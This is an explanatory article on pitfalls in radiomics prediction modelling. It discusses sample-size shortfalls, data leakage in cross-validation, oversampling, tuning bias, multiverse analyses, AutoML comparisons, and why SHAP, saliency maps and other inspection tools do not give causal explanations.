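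Zhong and colleagues applied the criteria to 116 radiomics studies published in seven leading radiology journals in 2023. The median training set had 150 patients, and the median final model had 14 predictors. Only 12 studies had enough training patients to meet all three criteria, and the median shortfall was 268 patients. When the team also counted test patients and required only the third criterion, 74 studies still failed. Only 11 studies gave any reason for their sample size.

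The real shortfall is probably larger. The formula requires the number of predictors a team considered, but Zhong and colleagues counted only those in the final model. They regard counting every extracted feature as nonsensical. With 1,000 features and an R² of 0.2, the formula would require about 40,000 patients, which is too many because most of the features overlap. But a team that picks 14 features out of 1,000 has had many more chances to overfit than a team that started with 14. The shortfall may also be larger because the audit covered only leading journals.

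One of its more hopeful findings is that studies testing their model at another hospital were much more likely to meet the weaker requirement. This is partly because the requirement counts test patients, so an extra test group helps a study pass.

Having too few patients also makes individual predictions unstable. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) use simulations and case studies to show that the risks a model assigns often depend heavily on which patients were in the development data. If the developers of the lung cancer model had recruited a different 150 patients, the man with a score of 0.7 might have received 0.4, even if the resulting model had a similar AUC. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* calls these alternative samples a multiverse and explains that results vary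 more between them when the samples are smaller.

### Three leaks and the right order of steps

With so many chance matches available, even slight contact between the test patients and the model can inflate the AUC. Harmonising with ComBat before the split is one example. Three others arise while the team is building the model:

| Step | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Select features using all patients, then split | Split, then select using only the training patients |
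| Oversampling | Add artificial patients, then split | Split, then add artificial patients to the training data only |
| Tuning | Pick the settings with the best score and report that score | Pick the settings on some patients and score them on others |

In cross-validation, researchers have to select the features again in every round, using only that round's training patients. They will usually select a somewhat different set each time.

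### Selecting features too early

Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, ran both orders on ten public radiomics datasets. He tried seven selection methods with several classifiers and compared the best AUC from each order. The wrong order always gave the higher AUC, by between 0.02 and 0.149. Five of the datasets show the range:

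| Dataset | Cases | Features | AUC, wrong order | AUC, right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, PET | 262 | 117 | 0.687 | 0.646 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 260 | 264 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 51 | 396 | 0.972 | 0.865 |
| Lung cancer, CT | 183 | 1,004 | 0.770 | 0.621 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 100 | 7,105 | 1.000 | 0.854 |

The bias tended to be larger in datasets with more features per patient. The leak made a good model look perfect in the last dataset, and made a model with little predictive power look usable in the lung CT data. Even the figures in the right-hand column are a little too high because of the tuning leak, since each is the best result from many combinations.

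Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*, found a larger effect in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They computed 1,284 features for 60 patients and predicted death within six months and within a year. The table shows AUCs when they selected features using all patients (leak) and using only the training folds (no leak). For shape features alone, they ran only the no-leak analysis.

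| Predictors | Six months, leak | Six months, no leak | One year, leak | One year, no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All radiomic features | 0.888 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.593 |
| Radiomic and clinical | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.698 |
| Shape features only | – | 0.873 | – | 0.763 |

For death within a year, closing the leak cut the AUC by 0.223. Becker and colleagues warn against treating this as typical, partly because of a discretisation error. They used bins 25 wide on normalised images, which left most tumours with only one or two grey levels and made the texture features mostly uninformative. A leak inflates the AUC most when there are many noisy features to select from. The team also used a very small sample, the first 60 of the 261 eligible patients in the public collection.

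The shape results suggest that starting with fewer features can improve a model. The AUC was higher for both outcomes with 42 shape features than with 1,284 features of all kinds. The team ran this analysis after discovering the error, and 60 patients are too few to establish that shape features are enough. Still, dropping features for a reason unrelated to the outcome doesn't reduce the number of patients available and causes no data leakage.

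It's hard to say how common early selection is. Becker and colleagues state that most published studies do it. Demircioğlu is more cautious, because many papers are so vague about their methods that readers can't tell whether the analysis was wrong or just badly described.

### Adding artificial patients too early

When one outcome is rare, a model can look accurate by always predicting the other. Many teams therefore balance the data by oversampling, which adds copies of the rare cases or creates artificial ones. The best-known method, SMOTE, creates a new case between two similar rare cases. If a feature is 10 in one patient whose cancer returned and 14 in another, SMOTE might add an artificial patient with a value of 12.

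If the team creates the artificial patient before splitting the data, the patient with a value of 14 may end up in the test set and the artificial patient in the training set. The model is then trained on a near-copy of a patient used to test it.

Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured the bias from oversampling before cross-validation on 15 datasets. Doing this raised the AUC by up to 0.34. The bias grew by roughly 0.10 each time the ratio of common to rare cases rose by one. On random data, where no model can do better than 0.5, oversampling first gave AUCs of up to 0.90. Undersampling first, which discards common cases, raised the AUC by at most 0.042 because it creates no near-copies.

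He also searched for radiomics papers from 2023 that mentioned such methods, and found signs of the error in 5 of 34. One earlier paper reported an AUC of 0.85 for detecting bone metastases that radiologists can't see on CT. He estimates that the true AUC is nearer 0.65 to 0.70, based on extrapolating from his rule of thumb rather than reanalysing the scans.

Another of his examples is a model for lung metastases in thyroid cancer, which had an AUC of 0.99 after oversampling and 0.85 after undersampling. He treats the gap as bias, but some of it could be due to lost data. Only 212 of the 9,738 patients had metastases, so undersampling to equal numbers would have discarded nearly all the patients without them.

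A team can check its own work for leaks like these by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and rerunning every step from the first use of the outcomes to the final score. After shuffling, the features can predict the outcomes only by chance. If the AUC still averages well above 0.5 over many shuffles, information is leaking somewhere.

### Tuning, and nested cross-validation

The third leak, which is harder to notice, comes from reporting the same cross-validated score that was used to choose the model. Cross-validation is a good way to choose the number of features, the classifier and its settings, such as the number of trees in a random forest. But if a team tries 100 combinations and reports the best score, that score is partly luck, because the winning combination happened to suit those particular folds.

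Setting test patients aside avoids this bias but makes the performance estimate less precise. With 60 test patients, 30 of whom had the event, an AUC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.87.

Nested cross-validation uses every patient for testing without using anyone for both jobs at once. With 200 patients, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the patients into five outer groups of 40 and set one group aside.
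2. Divide the other 160 into ten inner groups and use ordinary cross-validation on them to choose the features, classifier and settings.
3. Refit the chosen combination on all 160 and score it on the 40.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer groups set aside, and average the five scores.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of combination. It doesn't measure the performance of any single model, because the five rounds may choose different combinations. To get a final model, the team can run the inner procedure once more on all 200 patients. Nested cross-validation takes more computing. In this example, each combination needs 50 inner fits, compared with five for simple five-fold cross-validation.

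Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, compared the methods on 32 public datasets, each with more than 100 patients. He split each dataset in half ten times. Each time, he built a model and estimated its AUC on one half (the development half), then measured its AUC on the other. The table shows averages for final models refitted on the full development half.

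| Method | Estimated AUC | AUC on the other half | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 5 folds | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.092 |
| Simple, 10 folds | 0.763 | 0.662 | 0.102 |
| Simple, 5 folds, repeated 5 times | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.062 |
| 5 folds plus 30% held out | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.002 |
| Nested, 5 outer and 10 inner folds | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.000 |

A bias of 0.09 is large when the true AUC is only 0.16 above guessing. The bias varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The largest average bias, 0.128, came from keeping the ten cross-validation models and averaging their predictions instead of refitting one model. Part of that bias arose because the averaged model did worse on new patients (AUC 0.635), so the refitted models give a cleaner measure of the tuning leak.

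The bias was smaller in datasets with more patients, but had no clear link to the number of features. This differs from the 2021 result for early selection, probably because Demircioğlu now selected features inside the folds, where the number of combinations he tried mattered more than the number of starting features. He tried only a modest number of combinations, and a larger search could produce a larger bias.

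Advice on cross-validation from other fields doesn't carry over to radiomics. Wainer and Cawley had concluded that nested cross-validation makes no practical difference. Demircioğlu repeated the test on 110 datasets from the same general collection, which had enough cases for their number of features, and simple cross-validation overestimated the AUC by only 0.008. Prediction was also much easier on these datasets, with a mean AUC of 0.89, so chance could inflate the AUC less.

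The mean AUC of 0.66, from a careful analysis of published radiomics datasets, is well below what many papers report. Demircioğlu trained on half of each dataset, so models built on all the data would probably do somewhat better. But his test patients came from the same datasets as his training patients, so the figure doesn't include any loss of accuracy at other hospitals.

### Many defensible analyses

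A team can get an inflated result without making any of these errors. Suppose it could reasonably use any of five bin widths, two brightness scales, two outlier cut-offs, five feature selection methods and four classifiers. That makes 400 possible analyses. If the team tries a few and reports only the one that works best, readers can't tell how much of the result is luck.

*The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* uses two established names for this problem: "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices, and the "garden of forking paths" for the analyses they lead to. The problem can arise without dishonesty, because teams may look for a mistake and try another setting after a poor result but stop after a good one. Pozzi and colleagues cite a survey in which only one of 149 radiomics papers reported a negative finding. Journals' preference for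 positive results could explain much of that, but so could teams adjusting their analyses until they get a positive result.

A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable versions of an analysis and reports the whole spread of results. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Steegen and colleagues. *The Comet Toolbox*, which describes software for such analyses in brain imaging, distinguishes between looking for a result that holds across most versions and finding out which choices change the result.

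Moradmand, Molitoris and colleagues (2026) in effect carried out a multiverse analysis of head and neck cancer in *Impact of Radiomics Parameters and Clinical Integration on Prognostication*. They used CT scans of 752 patients from three hospitals to predict survival at two years. They ran the 400 analyses above twice, with and without clinical data, training on two hospitals and testing on the third. The best of the 800 models had an AUC of 0.817. The average AUC was 0.676 with radiomic features alone and 0.702 with clinical data added.

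Picking the best of 800 models by their results on the third hospital's patients is tuning on the test data. A paper that presented only that model would have reported an external test AUC of 0.817. Among the 20 models with the best-performing image settings and clinical data, the standard deviation of the AUC was about 0.05. If 400 independent models were equally good and their AUCs varied only by chance, with that standard deviation, the best would typically be about 0.15 above the average. The 0.817 was less than 0.15 above either average, so it is no evidence that one pipeline is better than the rest. Moradmand and colleagues recognise the problem and report mainly averages.

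No image setting was best throughout, and the individual choices had small effects. With radiomic features alone, the mean AUC was 0.689 for the smaller brightness scale and 0.663 for the larger. This difference may not be real. The larger scale multiplies every normalised brightness value by 100 instead of 50, so bins 30 wide on the larger scale should produce the same grey levels as bins 15 wide on the smaller one, and most texture features should be identical. Yet with the same outlier cut-off, the mean AUC was about 0.72 for the smaller scale and no more than about 0.69 for the larger. Unless the settings differed in some other way, an AUC gap of 0.03 can arise with almost no difference in the features.

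The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which versions a team includes. If two are really the same, the team counts one result twice. If some are plainly wrong, such as bins so wide that only one grey level remains, they can hide an effect that the sound versions would show. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to assess whether their options are defensible and equivalent, and discusses registering the plan in advance. Each added choice also multiplies the number of versions, so the analysis soon requires a lot of computation.

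### Automated machine learning

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that tries many combinations of features, classifiers and settings and picks one. Clinicians can use it without programming, and a well-designed tool runs every step inside the cross-validation folds. But it searches far more combinations than a person would.

*Radiomic approach to support multidisciplinary tumor board decision-making* describes a tool for two treatment decisions in lung cancer. The researchers tried 532 combinations for each decision and did all the preprocessing within the training folds, which prevents the first two leaks. Although they used nested cross-validation, they chose the combination with the highest mean AUC on the outer folds, so its score is too high.

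Lozano-Montoya, Soria-Olivas and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Machine Learning in Radiomics*, set out to compare eleven free tools on ten datasets with 74 to 577 patients each. Six of the tools were for general use and five were for radiomics or healthcare. Of those five, only Simplatab, which needs no programming, could be included in the comparison. Developers had abandoned two of the others, a third couldn't use features that other software had already computed, and the fourth failed to finish one of five folds within 72 hours.

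The table shows mean AUCs from five-fold cross-validation. They cover eight datasets, because results on the other two were too erratic. Where a tool had several modes, the table gives the result for the best one.

| Tool | Mean AUC | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Simplatab | 0.818 | About 1 hour |
| Autogluon | 0.787 | 5 hours |
| MLjar | 0.786 | 34 hours |
| LightAutoML | 0.782 | 6 minutes |
| TPOT | 0.769 | 2.5 hours |
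| PyCaret | 0.741 | 16 minutes |
| H2O AutoML | 0.720 | 30 seconds |

Among the general tools, longer searches barely improved performance. MLjar ran for 34 hours and scored only 0.004 higher than LightAutoML, which ran for six minutes. H2O came last, partly because it scored exactly 0.50 in every fold of the three smallest datasets, which suggests that it gave all the patients the same prediction.

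Simplatab's lead is harder to interpret. It had the highest AUC on all ten datasets, including the two erratic ones. In one of these, the tools predicted a gene mutation from CT scans of melanoma that had spread to the lungs. Simplatab scored 0.66, while every other tool scored between 0.42 and 0.57, close to guessing. Lozano-Montoya and colleagues suggest that Simplatab handles noisy data better, but a tool that fitted several models and reported whichever did best on the test fold would show the same pattern. Running Simplatab on shuffled outcomes would help to distinguish between these explanations.

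The tools were also hard to tell apart on most of the datasets, because a tool's AUC varied more from fold to fold than the average AUC varied between tools. The researchers single out a set of fatty tumours as a good exception, but most of the spread between tools there comes from H2O's failure. Without H2O, the standard deviation between tools falls from about 0.09 to 0.03, well below the typical variation between folds.

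Lozano-Montoya and colleagues conclude that the tools still lack proper support for harmonisation and for checking whether features are reproducible. They also found no accessible tool for survival analysis, which cancer research needs because length of follow-up varies between patients. Every tool in the comparison started from a finished table of features, so none could detect a problem in how the table was made. For two of the datasets, the features came from normalised images with a bin width of 25, so the texture features may have been as uninformative as in the glioblastoma study.

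The choice of features may matter more than the complexity of the classifier. *Exploring the complexities of radiomics* found this when using MRI from six centres to predict how rectal cancer responds to treatment.

### Imaging foundation models

An imaging foundation model is a large neural network trained on a very large number of scans, often without diagnoses, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. A radiomics team can run its own scans through the trained network and use the outputs as features. Because the network has already done most of the learning on other scans, a few hundred patients might be enough to train a predictive model on those features.

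If the network produces 1,000 numbers per tumour and the team picks ten, the team will mistake noise for signal just as easily as with handcrafted features, and all three leaks are still possible. For an earlier generation of networks, Zhong and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Demircioğlu whose title states its finding: *Deep features from pretrained networks do not outperform hand-crafted features in radiomics*. Newer models train on more data and may do better.

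Large-scale training does not guarantee that a foundation model will be stable across scanners. Noise and slice thickness are part of the image, so a network trained to reconstruct images has to represent them, although one trained on scans from many machines could learn to ignore the differences between them. As with handcrafted models, stability can be tested by comparing predictions for the same patients on two scanners. A convincing test for small samples would be to train the foundation model and a handcrafted one on the same 50, 100 and 200 patients, then score both on patients whose scans were not used to train either, including in the foundation model's original training.

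## What model inspection tools show and why it is not a causal explanation

Suppose the model gives the man with the lung tumour a score of 0.7, and his doctors ask why. They could be asking any of three questions:

1. Which of his feature values did the model use to reach 0.7?
2. Which features are associated with recurrence in patients like him?
3. What would happen to his risk if his tumour or his treatment changed?

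Inspection tools answer only the first question, and imperfectly. The second requires data on patients' outcomes, and the third requires evidence about causes.

### How the tools work

The simplest way to inspect a model is to read its coefficients. In logistic regression, a coefficient gives the change in the model's score, before conversion to a probability, when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The coefficients are comparable only if the features are on a common scale.

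Permutation importance measures how far a model's AUC falls when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients. It works with any model. *Beyond Gate Weights* (2026) describes a model that classifies kidney cancers from images and radiomic features. Shuffling the most important radiomic feature lowered the AUC of the model's radiomic part by 0.043 on average over 200 shuffles. This method can understate a feature's importance when other features duplicate it. If a model averages ten near-copies of one measurement, shuffling one copy barely changes the AUC, even though the model depends entirely on that measurement.

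SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides a single prediction among the features. It starts from the model's average prediction and gives each feature a positive or negative amount, so that the total equals the patient's prediction. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP reveals the patient's feature values one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Because the change can depend on which values are already known, SHAP averages it over every possible order. In symbols, the amount for feature i is:

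φ_i = sum over all S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S is any set of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in it. f(S) is the model's average prediction when only the values in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so programs use shortcuts or a sample of orders. To rank features for a whole group, researchers usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values across patients.

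LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many altered versions of one patient's data, such as copies of an image with different patches hidden. It then obtains the model's prediction for each version and fits a simple formula to those predictions. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, warn that LIME's results can be sensitive to the chosen settings.

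For neural networks that work directly on images, a saliency map is a heat map of the areas that most affected the prediction. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each voxel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, one of the most common, does a similar calculation for the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

### Different explanations for identical predictions

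Suppose two radiomic features, x1 and x2, are always equal. Each has a mean of 0, and in one patient both are 3. Model A computes 2 × x1, and model B computes x1 + x2. Both predict 6 for this patient, and they agree on every other patient. The table shows how each model's prediction changes as SHAP reveals the two values, using the mean in place of any value still hidden.

| Order | Model A | Model B |
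|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 → 6 → 6 | 0 → 3 → 6 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 0 → 0 → 6 | 0 → 3 → 6 |

In model A, x1 adds 6 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so SHAP assigns them 6 and 0. In model B, it assigns them 3 each. Both results correctly describe the arithmetic of their models. But no patient data could distinguish the two features, so model A's result is not evidence that x1 is more closely related to the disease than x2. A team that had built only model A might still report x1 as a biomarker, a measurable sign of a biological process.

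Model C computes 100 × x1 − 98 × x2. It also predicts 6, but its SHAP values are 300 for x1 and −294 for x2. If a new scanner raised x1 by 0.1 and left x2 unchanged, the prediction would rise by 0.2 in model A, 0.1 in model B and 10 in model C. Knowing what a model uses can therefore help developers foresee how it might fail, even if it reveals nothing about the disease.

Some versions of SHAP replace a hidden value with one that fits the revealed values, instead of using the mean. In this example, revealing either feature determines the other, so the first one revealed always takes the prediction from 0 to 6. Each feature then gets a value of 3 in all three models. This comes closer to answering the second question, but it credits x2 in model A even though that model never uses x2. Readers need to know which version a paper used.

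Real radiomic features are rarely identical, but many are highly correlated. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for displaying interactions between features, warns that SHAP may assign the joint influence of correlated features to one of them or split it between them. One remedy is to add up the SHAP values of related features, which gives 6 for all three models above. *Modality-level attribution and redundancy-aware radiomics for MRI-based differentiation* describes doing this by type of MRI in models that distinguish brain metastases of melanoma from those of lung cancer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that separate scores for each feature fail on some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can succeed. However, a group's score doesn't identify which of its features the model relies on.

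### What SHAP values leave out

A SHAP value also does not show how the prediction would change if the feature's value changed, even when features are uncorrelated. Suppose a model has one feature, its average prediction is 0.3, and its prediction for a certain patient is 0.6. The feature's SHAP value must be +0.3, because SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average. This is true whether the risk curve is rising at the patient's value, where a slightly higher value would raise the predicted risk, or has just passed a peak, where a slightly higher value would lower it.

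*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the amounts it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the amount assigned to each feature depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the patient. The theorem shows that, for models as flexible as a typical neural network, a user of such a method can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether the prediction rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to small changes in the feature at all.

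This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for every model of that type, but it doesn't show that SHAP misleads for most of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem is not confined to contrived models. Linear models are an exception because each SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the patient's distance from the mean, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the coefficient.

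The developers of the lung cancer model could instead query it directly by raising one texture value by 10%, leaving the man's other nine values alone, and seeing whether his score of 0.7 goes up. This reliably shows how the model behaves, but not what would happen in the man's body, because a real change in the tumour would usually alter several features at once.

### Tests of saliency maps

Durak and colleagues distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. A saliency map is plausible if it highlights what a radiologist would expect, and faithful if it reflects what the network actually computed. They note that some networks have detected collapsed lungs by relying on the chest drains used to treat them. A faithful map would highlight the drain, which would look wrong but reveal the problem. A map that highlighted the lung would be plausible but unfaithful, and a radiologist could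 not tell this from the map alone.

One way to test a heat-map method is to replace the network's learned parameters with random numbers and see whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this progressively in a well-known experiment, described by Durak and colleagues, and several widely used methods still produced similar maps. Those maps must have depended largely on edges and textures in the image, and hardly at all on what the network had learned.

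Another test checks whether the hottest point on the map lies inside the lesion experts marked. In a mammography study that Durak and colleagues cite, 41% of Grad-CAM maps, 30% of Grad-CAM++ maps and 35% of Eigen-CAM maps passed. Maps that failed may still have been faithful, because the network may have used tissue outside the lesion.

The same uncertainty applies to a proposed improvement to SHAP. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), ordinary SHAP maps of brain tumours on MRI are scattered across the brain, while a new method that treats correlated regions as groups gives maps centred on the tumour. The researchers present this as an advantage. But if the network used tissue elsewhere in the brain, the scattered map would be more accurate. A better check would be to hide the highlighted area, then hide an area of the same size elsewhere, and compare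 how much each changes the prediction.

Few teams make such checks. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, and 82% of them relied on explanations added after training. Only 193 of the 371 had validated their explanations in some way. Of those, 104 relied on the judgement of experts or users, which mostly measures plausibility, 10 used quantitative measures, and 74 combined methods. An earlier review, cited by Durak and colleagues, found that only one of 179 radiology studies using deep learning with explanations had formally measured how good its explanations were.

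No audit devoted to SHAP in handcrafted radiomics seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest equivalent, *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, covers molecular data. It reports that 22 of 59 studies used SHAP or a similar method, but only one tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust.

### Models of similar accuracy that use different features

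An inspection tool describes one trained model, and another model might predict just as well from other features. Demircioğlu (2022), in *Evaluation of the dependence of radiomic features on the machine learning model*, measured how often this happens. He combined eight feature selection methods with eight classifiers to get 64 models for each of 14 public radiomics datasets, then compared the best model for each dataset with the other 63.

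Of the 882 other models, 508 (58%) had an AUC that did not differ significantly from that of the best model. But they had mostly selected different features, with an average similarity to the best model's selection of 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.71, so the models were using partly the same information. But a correlation of 0.71 means that one feature accounts for only about half the variation in the other, so the two features may not reflect the same biology.

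The 58% probably overstates how many models were equally good, because a test on few patients can miss real differences. The figure also varied a lot with how well the outcome could be predicted. In a prostate cancer dataset where the best AUC was 0.98, only nine other models were comparable. In a brain tumour dataset where the best AUC was 0.67, 61 of the 63 were. An AUC of 0.67 is much more typical of radiomics under careful testing, so the choice of "important" features is likely to be most arbitrary in the situations researchers most often face.

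The features can also change when the same method is applied to slightly different patients. *Can radiomics outperform radiologists in predicting Ewing sarcoma response to neoadjuvant chemotherapy* lists the top ten features of its best model for this bone cancer. The selection method chose one of them 80.7% of the time, but none of the other nine more than 29%. *Robust Multicenter CT Radiogenomics for Dual EGFR and KRAS Prediction* (2026) applied SHAP to five versions of a model that predicts gene mutations in lung cancer. Two features had high SHAP values but appeared in only some of the versions.

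A high importance rank doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. In *Segmentation variability and radiomics stability for predicting triple-negative breast cancer subtype*, the researchers varied the tumour outlines and trained a model on each set. Two features had low agreement between outlines, with some ICCs below 0.75, but the models consistently selected them and SHAP ranked them as important.

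Importance rankings can still separate a strong signal from noise. *Evaluation of the Reliability and the Performance of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Radiomics* added random numbers to two prostate cancer datasets as fake features. The top fake features contributed about 0.5% to 1.2% of the total importance, compared with 8% to 23% for the top radiomic features. It is much harder to tell from a ranking which of several correlated features is responsible for the signal.

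Neha and Shukla recommend reporting three things for each important feature: the size of its effect, how often it is selected when the data are resampled, and how repeatable it is between scans. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* advises recalculating SHAP values on random samples of the patients and reporting a confidence interval. A feature's rank is unreliable if its interval is as wide as 0.02 to 0.30.

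### A texture signature that tracked tumour volume

A feature's name can be misleading even when every tool and every model agrees on that feature. *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, 2019) examined a well-known four-feature signature, using data on lung cancer and head and neck cancer. The signature had a concordance index (c-index) of 0.64 on external data. The c-index resembles the AUC but measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients has the event first.

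Welch and colleagues randomly rearranged the voxels in the scans while keeping the tumour outlines, which destroyed the texture but left the volume unchanged. The signature scored 0.64 for head and neck cancer and 0.60 for lung cancer. Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64. They concluded that the signature was a surrogate for volume and that texture and intensity added nothing relevant to the prediction.

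Three of the four features correlated strongly with volume, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.99 according to *Vulnerabilities of radiomics*, a German commentary on the study. The highest were for grey-level non-uniformity and a wavelet-filtered version of it. A run is a row of neighbouring voxels with the same grey level. Grey-level non-uniformity is the sum of the squared run counts for each grey level, divided by the total number of runs.

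Suppose a tumour has 100 runs, 50 dark and 50 bright. Its grey-level non-uniformity is (50² + 50²) / 100, or 50. A tumour twice as large with the same pattern has 100 dark and 100 bright runs, giving a value of (100² + 100²) / 200, or 100. The value has doubled although the texture is identical. SHAP could correctly show that a model relied on this feature, and a doctor would naturally but wrongly take this to mean that the tumour's texture was driving the prediction.

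Dividing by the number of runs a second time removes the direct link with size and gives a value of 0.5 for both tumours. The top radiomic feature in the kidney cancer model was normalised in this way, but was based on patches instead of runs. It could still correlate with volume if larger tumours have a different texture.

The study by Welch and colleagues shows that teams should check whether a radiomics model merely measures volume, though it doesn't show that every model does. *Non-invasive liver fibrosis screening on CT images using radiomics* trained models on volume alone, which had AUCs of only 0.50 and 0.60 in two sets of scans. Volume was unlikely to be a major problem there, because all the regions were spheres of the same radius. *A Brainstem Radiomics Framework to Distinguish Progressive Supranuclear Palsy from Parkinson's Disease* tested how strongly each family of features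 correlated with brainstem volume after SHAP had ranked several texture features highly. Checks like these, and the test with shuffled voxels, need no new patients.

### Reading SHAP values as biology

Some guidance encourages researchers to draw medical conclusions from inspection tools. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends SHAP and LIME, and says that interpretability "can transform statistical predictions into clinical insights".

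Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating MR dynamic radiomics and clinical parameters for machine learning-based prediction*, built a model to predict whether cancer of the nasopharynx, the area behind the nose, would shrink after chemotherapy. They trained it on 151 patients from two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.86 in 65 other patients from those hospitals and 0.93 in 87 patients from a third. One input is an imaging score that combines 26 texture features, each measured as the change between MRI scans taken before and shortly after contrast agent was injected. The table shows the four predictors with the highest average SHAP values.

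| Predictor | Average size of SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Imaging score | 0.219 |
| Music therapy and psychological counselling score | 0.199 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme in the blood) | 0.177 |
| Tumour stage | 0.156 |

Guo and colleagues interpret the imaging score as a sign of blood supply, reasoning that a tumour with more blood flow receives more of the drug. This is plausible because the contrast agent also travels in the blood. But SHAP can't test this interpretation, and the study didn't include the type of MRI that tracks contrast agent over time, which would have allowed a direct comparison. The imaging score's top rank is unsurprising because the team had chosen its 26 features and weights to predict response.

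The counselling score combines anxiety and depression, engagement with music therapy, and attendance at counselling sessions. The researchers suggest that such support may lower stress hormones and so help the immune system fight the tumour. The consistent direction of the SHAP values does not support this idea, although the researchers regard it as support. Healthier patients might both attend more sessions and respond better to chemotherapy, which would give the SHAP values the same direction even if counselling had no effect on tumours.

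Guo and colleagues give most of the necessary warnings. They acknowledge that patients with a better outlook may be more able to take part, advise against using the counselling score to guide treatment, and caution against treating SHAP as an explanation of causes. They can conclude that their model relied on the imaging and counselling scores and, from a separate regression analysis, that both were associated with response. Neither finding shows that good blood supply made the chemotherapy work or that more music therapy would shrink tumours. They also cite a review of 52 randomised trials in which music interventions reduced anxiety and depression, which is causal evidence about mood but not about tumours.

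### What a causal claim needs

A causal argument usually begins with a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a texture feature in lung cancer, arrows might run from tumour size to both texture and recurrence, from the scanner to texture, and from treatment to recurrence. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of brain haemorrhage, includes such a diagram alongside its SHAP analysis and describes the pathways as hypothesised. The diagram doesn't test whether these pathways exist, but it shows which variables a team has to control for.

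The table gives a hypothetical example with 200 patients, in which tumour size is a confounder because it affects both texture and recurrence. Each cell shows the number of patients whose cancer returned.

| | High texture value | Low texture value |
|---|---|---|
| Large tumours | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Small tumours | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All patients | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

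Recurrence is almost twice as common among patients with a high texture value, but texture makes no difference among tumours of similar size. A model with only the texture feature would predict better than chance, and SHAP would attribute its predictions entirely to that feature. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature*, a study of kidney cancer, makes the same point about tumour size, which doctors already know from routine scans. The hospital can also be a confounder, as the ComBat experiments showed.

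A team can control only for the confounders it has measured, and controlling for everything it has measured would be a mistake. Suppose a drug prevents recurrence by shrinking tumours. Comparing treated and untreated patients whose tumours were the same size after treatment would hide the drug's benefit. Statistical software can't determine which variables to include, so the team has to choose them using the diagram and medical knowledge.

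*Incorporating radiomics into clinical trials*, an expert consensus, says that conventional imaging biomarkers start from a known property of the tissue and go through technical, biological and clinical validation. Radiomics starts from the data, with no assumption about biology, so researchers must look for the biological link afterwards. To show that a feature reflects a biological property, such as the density of blood vessels, they need tissue from the part of the tumour that the feature describes.

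Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *A radiomics-based interpretable model to predict the pathological grade*, used CT to predict the grade of pancreatic neuroendocrine tumours. SHAP ranked two texture features highest, and the team compared them with two laboratory measures of cell division, the Ki-67 index and the mitotic count. Both features differed significantly between tumours with low and high Ki-67, and one also differed with the mitotic count.

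This is weaker evidence than it appears, because pathologists use those same two measures to assign the grade. A feature that predicts the grade will almost certainly differ between the groups, whatever it reflects in the tissue. A stronger study would sample spots with high and low feature values within the same tumour and have a blinded pathologist measure a property that played no part in training the model, such as vessel density.

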